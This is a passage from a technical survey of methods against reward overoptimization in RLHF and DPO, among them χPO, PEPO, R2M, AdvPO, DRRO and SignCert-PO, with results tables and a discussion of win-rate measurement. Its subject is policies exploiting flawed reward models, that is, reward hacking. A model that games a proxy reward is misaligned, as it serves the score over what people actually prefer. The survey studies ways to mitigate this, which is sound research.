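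χPO's guarantee assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the responses in the data come from the reference policy, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty. The best β depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, the bound grows with C(π*) itself instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind for general preference models. Covering the equilibrium policy isn't enough there, because finding it also requires information about the opponents that could beat it.

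They tested χPO by training a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows win rates against a baseline, in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the usual settings, in the top row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training runs for too long or β is too small. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger total penalty at the same β, since χPO adds the chi-squared term to the KL term. Bad settings therefore hurt χPO much less than DPO, but these results don't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO. χPO still lost more than eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05, so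 it did not eliminate overoptimization.

### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler remedy is to keep training the policy to imitate good responses while it learns from comparisons. Zhihan Liu and colleagues (2024), along with two other groups in the same year, add a supervised term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO(π) − αβ · E[log π(y | x)]

Here y is sampled from a known baseline policy, and the chosen responses in the dataset can serve as those samples. The supervised term penalizes moving probability from both responses in a pair to responses outside the data, which DPO's loss alone allows.

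This method also has a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single policy, but only if the policy class is convex. A convex class contains every mixture of its policies, where a mixture answers like one policy some of the time and like another the rest of the time. A network of fixed size can't generally represent such mixtures. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without convexity, and that the supervised term does not prevent this in their hard examples. The term may still help in practice, but the theory does not establish that for a language model.

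Dai and colleagues (2025) propose behaviour-supported regularisation, which penalises responses outside the reward model's training data rather than every departure from the reference policy. This can leave the policy free to change among responses that the data support.

### When nobody knows where the data came from

χPO needs the probabilities of the dataset's responses under the policy that wrote them. Many public datasets don't allow this. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

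Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid the problem with an ensemble of policies. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a small adapter on each part with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then combines the resulting policies π₁, …, π_L by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response:

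π_out(y | x) ∝ min over i of π_i(y | x) · exp(−ζ_i(x))

where ζ_i(x) puts the members on a common scale for each prompt. Ignoring this adjustment, suppose three members give one response probabilities of 20%, 18% and 1%, and another response 10%, 12% and 11%. The mean would favour the first response slightly. PEPO favours the second by ten to one, because all three members support it.

The system can sample without summing the minimum probability over all possible responses, which would be infeasible. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to that response, divided by the probability assigned by the member it was drawn from. If the members disagree strongly, the system may reject many responses before accepting one. A faster version combines the members' probabilities one token at a time.

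PEPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match, and developers do not need to know where the responses came from or how good the coverage is. However, the proof treats each prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses. For text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that number has 470 digits. The theorem therefore helps explain how the method works but does not give a useful bound for a language model.

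The guarantees require the following:

| Method | What the comparisons must cover | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Every policy that training could choose | The policy class contains the optimum |
| χPO | The policy one hopes to match | Responses come from the known reference policy |
| DPO with a supervised loss | The policy one hopes to match and a known baseline | Convex policy class |
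| PEPO | The policy one hopes to match | Finite table of prompts and responses |

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured each method's win rate at its best epoch against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama 3 8B, the faster version of PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, χPO 70.7%, and DPO with a supervised loss 69.7%. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble had two or three members. Larger ensembles did worse with two of the models because each member had less data.

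An ensemble can do better because averaging removes noise, as the mean rule did for reward models, so these win rates alone don't show that taking the minimum caused the improvement. PEPO also generates text more slowly than DPO. Because it never produces a single trained network, later stages of training would have no checkpoint to start from, so Barla and colleagues recommend it for the last stage.

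### Refreshing the reward model

Pessimism lowers rewards for unfamiliar responses because the reward model is unreliable on them. The alternative is to make the reward model more reliable on those responses as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues did this by collecting new human comparisons every week, which is expensive. Off-policy correction is cheaper because it needs no new labels. It refits the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. However, the weights can become extreme, as in DRPO, and reweighting can't make up for responses that are missing from the data.

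*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors that the policy computes while processing a response. An attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this layer and the output layer, which adds little overhead to training.

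R2M gets its labels from the reward model itself. For each prompt, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group and treats them as the preferred and rejected responses in a Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term spreads the scores within the group apart, because responses become more alike during training and their scores bunch together.

The researchers added R2M to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The next table gives win rates in percent for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, and for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Reddit summaries:

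| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 30.2 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| More training of the reward model beforehand | 32.2 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Refreshing only the output layer | 31.8 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 38.2 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Refreshing alone helped little on AlpacaEval 2 and made the summaries worse. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 26.4%, so the information from the policy seems to matter. With Llama 3 as the policy, the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

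That accuracy was measured on responses in an existing dataset, not on those of the trained policy, where overoptimization happens. The labels could also reinforce the reward model's errors. If the model overrates lists, it will score a response with a list highest, and the update will teach it to prefer that response even more. R2M also gave higher rewards than the fixed model and let the policy move further from the reference, so it did not make the policy more cautious. The better win rates suggest that these changes were mostly improvements, but the method adds no new evidence about what people prefer.

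### What pessimism gives up

An unusual response may be unusual because it is better than anything the reference policy normally produces. Pessimism lowers its reward anyway, and the four-response example shows the cost. The data could not distinguish between B and C, so the fitted reward was as likely to be right as wrong if both possibilities were equally plausible beforehand. The table gives the expected true reward in each case, with β = 0.1:

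| Policy | Fitted reward wrong | Fitted reward right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| χPO | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On average, χPO does no better than DPO here. It avoids the very bad result but gives up much of the very good one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer would do. For a system that has to be reliable, a policy that ends up far worse than its starting point is a serious failure, and χPO's guarantee limits that risk.

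Pessimism can also raise the average true reward, because the responses with the highest scores tend to be ones the reward model overrates. If the uncertainty were the same for every response, subtracting it would change nothing. Subtracting it helps when the error is larger for some responses than for others, because those with large errors are then overrepresented among the highest scores.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that keeping the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original is too conservative, because it penalises every unusual response, whether or not the reward model scores it correctly. They instead estimate uncertainty separately for each response. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error on a new response means that the response is probably unlike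 the typical ones, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from its reward.

They tested this with best-of-n sampling rather than fine-tuning, using Llama 3.2 3B and up to 512 responses per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy with the ordinary reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

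The network had learned only from GSM8K responses, but the penalty also helped on other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy at n = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty added. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the response with the smallest prediction error raised accuracy to 22.1%. Evidently the reward model was so poor on these tasks that any reliance on it did harm. The response with the smallest error is the most typical one, and choosing it is the most conservative selection possible. The result is therefore stronger evidence for caution than for the method's ability to recognise unusual responses that are better.

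In the 2023 experiments, the minimum and variance rules, combined with a small KL penalty, stopped overoptimization without a notable loss of gold reward. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean usually did as well as the more cautious rules, which suggests that much of an ensemble's benefit comes from more accurate scores rather than from pessimism.

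## Training for the worst plausible reward

The pessimistic rules for reward models lower the score of one response at a time. A max-min method instead starts from an ambiguity set, here a collection of complete reward functions that could all be right, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one:

max over π of min over r in R of E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

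For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function in the ambiguity set R that gives the policy the lowest value. Training raises this lowest value. If the true reward function is in R, the policy's true value is guaranteed to be at least this high. KLDPO and WDPO solve a similar problem, but their adversary changes the mix of training examples instead of the reward function.

An adversary that must pick a whole reward function has less freedom than one that can lower each response's score separately. Suppose two reward functions are plausible. One scores response A 1 and response B 0, the other scores A 0 and B 1, and both score response C 0.3. The lowest scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C, so a policy trained on those minimums would always answer C. But A and B never both score 0 under the same function, so a policy that gives each of them half the time averages 0.5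 under either function. Without a KL penalty, that policy is the max-min choice. The adversary in Hahami and colleagues' formula also treats each response separately, so the formula can't account for this kind of relationship between responses' scores.

### Reward-robust RLHF

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, build the set from a reward model with five output heads on one shared network. Each head produces a mean and a standard deviation, and its score is a random draw from that normal distribution. The mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation serves as the nominal reward. Training maximises

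J(π) = λ · J_nominal(π) + (1 − λ) · J_worst(π)

At λ = 1 this is ordinary RLHF, and at λ = 0 only the worst case counts. Yan and colleagues keep the nominal term because training only for the worst case often gives mediocre results everywhere and depends heavily on modelling the set precisely.

The experiments used PPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct at six values of λ and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher than with ordinary RLHF at λ = 0.4 and 1.40% higher at λ = 0.6. After 800 steps, the differences were 2.42% and 2.03%. By then, ordinary RLHF had lost accuracy on some tests, including the GSM8K math problems. None of these benchmarks measures whether people prefer the answers.

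In another experiment, every head gave random scores with a standard deviation of 1. Training on the minimum of the heads did less damage than training on ordinary random scores, and giving every response a reward of zero did the least damage. The minimum of five such scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.67, so the policy had less noise to learn from. Some of the benefit in the main experiment may likewise come from a weaker training signal.

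### AdvPO

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Its last layer computes a weighted sum φᵀe(x, y), where e(x, y) is a vector of features and φ holds the weights. Their method, AdvPO, keeps the features fixed and lets the adversary choose any weights that satisfy

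(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

where φ̂ are the fitted weights and b sets the size of the set. The matrix M is the sum of eeᵀ over all the responses in the reward model's training data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The adversary can therefore change a weight very little if the training data contain many strong examples of its feature, and much more if they don't.

AdvPO also subtracts the reward of some reference responses, such as good human answers or samples from the supervised model. This keeps the method from becoming too pessimistic, and it cancels any constant that the adversary could add to every response to a prompt. The worst-case lead over the reference responses is then

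φ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses.

Suppose that b = 1, there are two features, and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Half the policy's responses have features (1, 1), the other half have (1, −1), and the reference responses average (0, 0). If each response were penalised separately, the penalty would be about 1.0 per response, nearly all of it due to the unfamiliar second feature. The second feature cancels in the average, so g = (1, 0) and AdvPO's penalty is only 0.1. No single change to the second weight could lower the reward for both kinds of response. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is in general less conservative than per-response penalties. They assume an infinitely wide network when they link the ellipsoid to the true reward.

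They tested AdvPO with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, using human labels alongside GPT-4 because GPT-4's verdicts depended on the order of the responses. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses in percent, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Opponent | HH, wins | HH, losses | TL;DR, wins | TL;DR, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 20 | 75 | 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25 | 55 | 39 |
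| Per-response penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43 | 30.5 | 77 | 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |

On TL;DR, much of AdvPO's gain over PPO came from the dataset's high-quality reference responses. Its lead shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used them, so 16 points is the better estimate of what the adversary adds.

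Other work from this period uses the same idea. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues look for the best policy against an adversarially chosen reward model, and from this they derive the supervised loss that some developers add to DPO. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) design pessimistic objectives for policies trained on reward or preference models.

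### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

A developer may know little about a reward model except that it is roughly right on ordinary responses. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) represent this knowledge as an ambiguity set containing every reward function whose correlation with the reward model is c, measured on the reference policy's behavior.

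Scale the proxy p so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every reward in the set, scaled in the same way, then has the form c · p + √(1 − c²) · u, where u also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with p. The adversary is free to choose u. The worst-case improvement over the reference policy is

c · E_π[p] − √(1 − c²) · √(χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[p]²)

The chi-squared divergence χ² equals C(π) − 1, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient that χPO controls. Subtracting E_π[p]² leaves the part of the policy's change that the proxy doesn't account for, all of which the adversary can use against the policy.

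This guarantee is strict. If c = 0.4 and training raises the average proxy reward by one standard deviation, the worst-case improvement is positive only when χ² is below 1.19. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the ordinary RLHF solution with this gain has χ² = 1.72 and a worst-case improvement of −0.38, even though its KL divergence is just 0.5. With c = 0.9, the limit on χ² rises to 5.3. If the reference policy never gives a response, the set of plausible rewards places no limit on how bad that response could be.

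Liu, Sun and Zheng offer a narrower set of rewards for cases where this is too cautious. It contains only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time in a traffic simulation. They ran five seeds in each of five environments. Four were simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and watering tomatoes. The fifth was an RLHF task with a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. They did not test the narrower set on the glucose and RLHF tasks because the rewards there had only one feature.

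The baseline was occupancy-regularized policy optimization, which trains on a fixed proxy and penalises the square root of χ². The max-min policies had better worst-case returns, as expected, since they were trained to maximise them. The true reward is the more useful comparison, and there the max-min policies were competitive but their advantage was less clear. In the RLHF task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than the max-min policy.

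### A penalty from the comparison graph

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response its own interval. The true reward may differ from the estimate by at most κ(y), so the worst case is the estimate minus κ(y). Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_robust(y | x) ∝ π_DPO(y | x) · exp(−κ(y)/β)

A developer can therefore make an existing DPO policy robust by reweighting its responses instead of training it again.

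The radius κ comes from a graph whose points are the responses, with each edge weighted by the number of times raters compared the two responses it connects. The graph's Laplacian matrix L has each response's total number of comparisons on its diagonal and minus the pairwise counts elsewhere. κ(y) is proportional to the square root of y's diagonal entry in L⁺, the pseudoinverse of L. In the AuxDPO example with 50 comparisons between responses 1 and 3 and 5 for each of the other two pairs, those square roots are 0.126, 0.211 and 0.126 for responses 1, 2 and 3. Response 2, which people like best, gets a penalty 1.7 times as large as the others.

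In a small gridworld, the robust policy earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. For the language model test, Ahmed and colleagues did not use the graph, but reweighted the responses of Qwen2.5 0.5B on HH by how ambiguous the DPO model found each comparison. This widened the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses, but accuracy on preference pairs stayed at 58%. The graph is hard to use for open-ended text because it has to connect all the responses, and most of a new policy's responses appear in no comparison.

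### Why worst-case value can be too cautious

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that maximising the worst-case value discards useful information in the reward model. They define the ambiguity set through a Wasserstein distance between distributions of rewards. Only the average reward matters to the policy, so for one prompt the set reduces to all rewards s with

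Σ|s_i − r̂_i| ≤ δ

where r̂_i is the proxy reward of response i and δ is the adversary's budget. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case value of a policy is

Σ π_i r̂_i − δ · max π_i

because the adversary does most harm by spending the whole budget on the response that the policy gives most often. The penalty is the same whether that response has the highest proxy reward or the lowest. The policy's best defence is to spread its probability evenly over several responses, even where the reward model ranks one above another.

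### Minimising regret

Regret is how much more reward the best policy would get than the trained policy under the same reward function. Wang and colleagues minimise the largest regret under any reward function in the set, which they call distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO). Lowering the reward of every response by the same amount doesn't change the regret, because the best policy's reward falls too.

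The adversary again has a simple best choice. For a fixed reward function, some single response i is the best one to give every time. Raising its reward by δ increases the regret by δ(1 − π_i), since the policy itself gives that response with probability π_i. No other use of the budget adds more. The worst-case regret is therefore

max over i of [r̂_i + δ(1 − π_i)] − Σ π_j r̂_j

The adversary picks the response with the largest r̂_i − δπ_i, which combines a high score with a low probability. The danger here is that a response the policy rarely gives turns out to be very good, whereas under worst-case value the danger is that a common response turns out to be bad.

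The optimal policy follows from a threshold t. If response 1 has the highest score, every other response gets

π_i = max(r̂_i − t, 0)/δ

and response 1 gets the remaining probability. The threshold starts at the top score and moves down. Each step down lowers the largest r̂_i − δπ_i by the same amount, but it also moves probability to responses with lower scores. The threshold stops when the score gaps r̂_1 − r̂_i of the responses above it add up to more than δ, because going further would then cost more than it gains. Otherwise it stops when Σ max(r̂_i − t, 0), now including response 1, equals δ. Below that point response 1 would itself have too little probability.

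Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. With δ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.65, because the first two rewards exceed it by 0.35 and 0.15, which add up to δ. Each response's probability is its excess over the threshold divided by δ, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With δ = 2, the threshold falls to 0, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Budget δ | Best worst-case value | Smallest worst-case regret |
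|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

At δ = 0.5, the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a worst-case regret of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for always giving response 1 and 0.35 for splitting evenly between responses 1 and 2.

If the proxy ranks every response correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy. Wang and colleagues prove this for any set of responses. In the example with δ = 0.5 and an accurate proxy, the regret policy earns 0.94 and the worst-case-value policy earns 0.90. But with a correct ranking, always giving response 1 would be better than either. Overoptimization happens when the ranking is wrong near the top, and in that case the worst-case-value policy can earn more than the regret policy. If response 1 is really worth only 0.5, which the budget allows, the regret policy earns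 0.59 and the worst-case-value policy earns 0.65.

They also compare upper bounds on regret when the policies must stay near the initial one. The bound for worst-case value depends on how far a policy's responses go beyond the reward model's data. The bound for DRRO depends on how much the policy differs from plausible rivals on those responses, so anything they have in common cancels. The DRRO bound can be much smaller when the rivals are similar, though it isn't always smaller.

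With a very large budget, both objectives lead to a uniform distribution. A language model would then produce every string of tokens equally often, so its output would be nonsense. A KL penalty would instead return the policy to its reference model when uncertainty is high, but Wang and colleagues leave it out.

### A bonus for GRPO

The threshold rule can't train a language model directly, because nobody can list every response to a prompt. The model can instead be trained by gradient descent on the worst-case regret, where each step is the same as a step of ordinary reward maximisation with a bonus of δ for the response that the adversary would pick.

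In the example with δ = 0.5, suppose the policy gives the three responses 90%, 10% and 0% of the time. Their values of r̂_i − δπ_i are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.2, so response 2 gets the bonus. This raises its reward to 1.3, above response 1's 1.0, so training moves probability towards it. At (0.7, 0.3, 0), the first two values are both 0.65 and the policy is optimal.

GRPO samples only a small group of responses, and the one that the adversary would pick may not be among them. The main version of DRRO therefore spreads the bonus smoothly across the group, giving response i the amount δσ_i, where σ_i is proportional to exp((r̂_i − δπ_i)/τ). A smaller temperature τ concentrates the bonus on fewer responses. Training then normalises the new rewards within the group and continues as in GRPO. A simpler "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one sampled response.

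The probability of a complete response is extremely small, so the implementation divides it by the total for the group and rescales the budget to match. For a group of G responses with rescaled probabilities π̃_k and a rescaled budget δ̃, the bonus is

δ̃ · G · exp((r̂_k − δ̃π̃_k)/τ) / Σ_j [exp((r̂_j − δ̃π̃_j)/τ)/π̃_j]

The rescaling assumes that the responses in a group are about equally likely. If 16 equally likely responses have the same score and δ̃ = 40, each gets a bonus of 2.5. If one of them is instead a million times less likely than the others, its term dominates the sum and every bonus falls below 0.0001. A response of 128 tokens reaches roughly that ratio if its tokens are on average 10% less likely, so the bonus in practice may often be far from the theoretical one.

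### How DRRO performed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct on HH prompts for 300 updates, with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty for any method. The proxy was a 184-million-parameter reward model fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, a larger model of the same type. The two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five seeds, with the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point. Rewards are improvements over the initial policy.

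| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with the variance rule | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation (BSPO) | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM, which penalises unusual responses | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
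| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The worst-case-value method did worse than methods with no protection, which supports the objection to it. But its budget was fixed, while the budget of the best DRRO run grew with the KL divergence, so the gap between 0.79 and 1.43 is not due only to the choice between value and regret. The hard version of DRRO did worse than GRPO and PPO, so minimising regret is not enough without the smooth bonus and the growing budget. Wang and colleagues chose those settings by searching over budgets and temperatures. The ensembles combined five small, dissimilar reward models, which may explain why they did worse here than in earlier experiments.

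Overoptimization was more severe and the methods' results were further apart with a weaker proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. With a proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the methods did about equally well. All these scores come from another reward model, not from people.

### SignCert-PO

GRPO makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. The difference from the average is the response's advantage. If the reward model gets the advantage's sign wrong, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose advantage would flip sign after a small change to the reward model.

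As in AdvPO, only the weights of the last layer change. Let h_j be the features of response j, h̄ the average features of its group and A_j its advantage. Changing the weights by a vector v changes the advantage by vᵀ(h_j − h̄), so the shortest vector that brings it to zero has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

This is the certified radius. If the weights may change by up to ε, the worst-case advantage is the original one multiplied by

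ρ_j = 1 − ε/Δ_j

Suppose a response has an advantage of 0.2 and its features lie at a distance of 2 from the group's average, so its radius is 0.1. With ε = 0.05, its weight is 0.5, and the response counts as if its advantage were 0.1. At a distance of 5, the radius would be 0.04 and the weight −0.25. Training would then make the response slightly less likely, even though the reward model scores it above average. Ono and colleagues don't set negative weights to zero.

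The method uses a separate adversary for each response, which is more conservative than using one for the whole group. A shared adversary couldn't lower the sum of the advantages, because that sum is zero whatever the weights are. If it lowers the policy's expected reward instead, the penalty depends only on the policy's average features and doesn't single out unreliable responses.

The certificate covers changes to the last layer only. To a first approximation, the radius for changes to the whole reward model is never larger than the last-layer radius and can be much smaller. In tests with Pythia 1B, responses with a larger radius kept their sign more often when noise affected the whole model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A large radius doesn't prove that the reward model is right. If the reward model firmly overrates answers with lists, for instance, no small change to the last layer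 will expose the mistake.

### Results for SignCert-PO

Ono and colleagues trained each proxy on preferences from a gold judge, which was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against human-written responses. The AlpacaFarm columns use general instructions. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation.

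| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with the variance rule | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
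| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it did clearly worse than BSPO and slightly worse than Dr. GRPO. Its largest leads were with Pythia 1B on TL;DR and Qwen2.5 1.5B on AlpacaFarm, where training with Dr. GRPO had made the model worse. With Qwen2.5 3B, its lead was about one point on TL;DR and two on AlpacaFarm, and the AlpacaFarm result varied by 3.4 points between seeds. SignCert-PO's figures are averages of three seeds, while several baseline figures come from a single run.

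SignCert-PO helped most when the proxy reward model had little training data. It still needs a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr. GRPO. With a weight of 0.01, Dr. GRPO's gold reward peaked partway through training, but that peak was still below SignCert-PO's final gold reward, so stopping Dr. GRPO early would not have closed the gap.

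### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much access to the reward model they require:

| Method | Extra models | Data and access |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-robust RLHF | A reward model with five heads | Preference data to train the heads |
| AdvPO | None | The reward model's features and training data, and reference responses |
| Correlated proxies | A network that estimates how far the policy has moved | Proxy scores and samples from the reference policy |
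| Graph-based DPO | None | The number of comparisons for each pair |
| DRRO | A better reward model to set the budget | Proxy scores and response probabilities |
| SignCert-PO | None | The reward model's last layer and its features |

Developers often use reward models that someone else trained, without access to the training data, so they can't use AdvPO, which needs that data. SignCert-PO needs only the reward model, and DRRO can work with just the reward model's scores. Both also add almost no computation. With Pythia 1B on eight GPUs, a training step took 7.5 seconds with either Dr. GRPO or SignCert-PO, 9.9 with BSPO and 10.9 with AdvPO.

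### Choosing the size of the set

A set of plausible rewards that is too small may leave out the true reward, and then the guarantee no longer holds. One that is too large makes the policy give up improvements that the reward model predicted correctly. Theory gives formulas for the size of AdvPO's ellipsoid and of the graph-based intervals, but they contain constants that are hard to know for a real language model.

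Researchers mostly tune the size of the set of plausible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values of the correlation c and kept the one with the best worst-case return (c = 0.4 for RLHF). They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating DRRO's starting budget from the gap between the proxy and a stronger reward model on a few prompts. The budget then grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy.

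For SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues set ε to a percentile of the radii in each batch. At the 40th percentile, ε is larger than the radius of 40% of the responses, and training reverses the update for those responses. This way, they don't need to know the scale of the rewards, but the share of responses with reversed updates stays the same however accurate the reward model is. They selected the percentile, and the baselines' settings, by win rate under the gold judge.

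Tuning with a gold model makes these methods look easier to use than they are. A developer who had a clearly better reward model could train against it directly, unless it was too slow or expensive to score every response. A developer without one can instead have people compare the policies trained with a few different sizes.

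## How win rates are measured and what they can show

Most of the evidence for robust methods comes from win rates. Besides the trained policy, a win rate depends on the test prompts, the judge, the opponent and the settings that researchers chose for each method. Changing any of these four can change the win rate by more than the gap between two robust methods.

### From single comparisons to a win rate

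A test starts with n prompts that neither policy saw in training. Each policy writes one response to each prompt, and a judge compares the two. When Xu and colleagues tested DRPO, for example, GPT-4o-mini read the prompt and both responses, wrote one sentence comparing them, and then named the better one. Let s_i be 1 if the first policy wins on prompt i, 0 if it loses and ½ if the responses tie. The estimated win rate is

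Ŵ = (1/n) Σ s_i

Yang, Mei and colleagues also count a tie as half a win, so the two policies' win rates add up to 100%. Other studies drop ties or list them separately, which matters when ties are common. AdvPO won 31% of its comparisons with PPO on HH, lost 20% and tied the other 49%. Its win rate is 55.5% if ties count as half a win and 61% if they are left out.

Some judges return a probability instead of a verdict. AlpacaEval's win rate, for example, is the probability that its judge prefers the tested model's response, averaged over 805 instructions. Verdicts and probabilities can give very different win rates when people are divided. Suppose again that 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference policy gives each answer half the time. A policy that always answers A then wins 62% of people's votes. A judge that always names the more popular answer would report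 75%, because A always beats B and ties with itself. A win rate of 90% from such a judge doesn't mean that 90% of people would choose the policy's answers.

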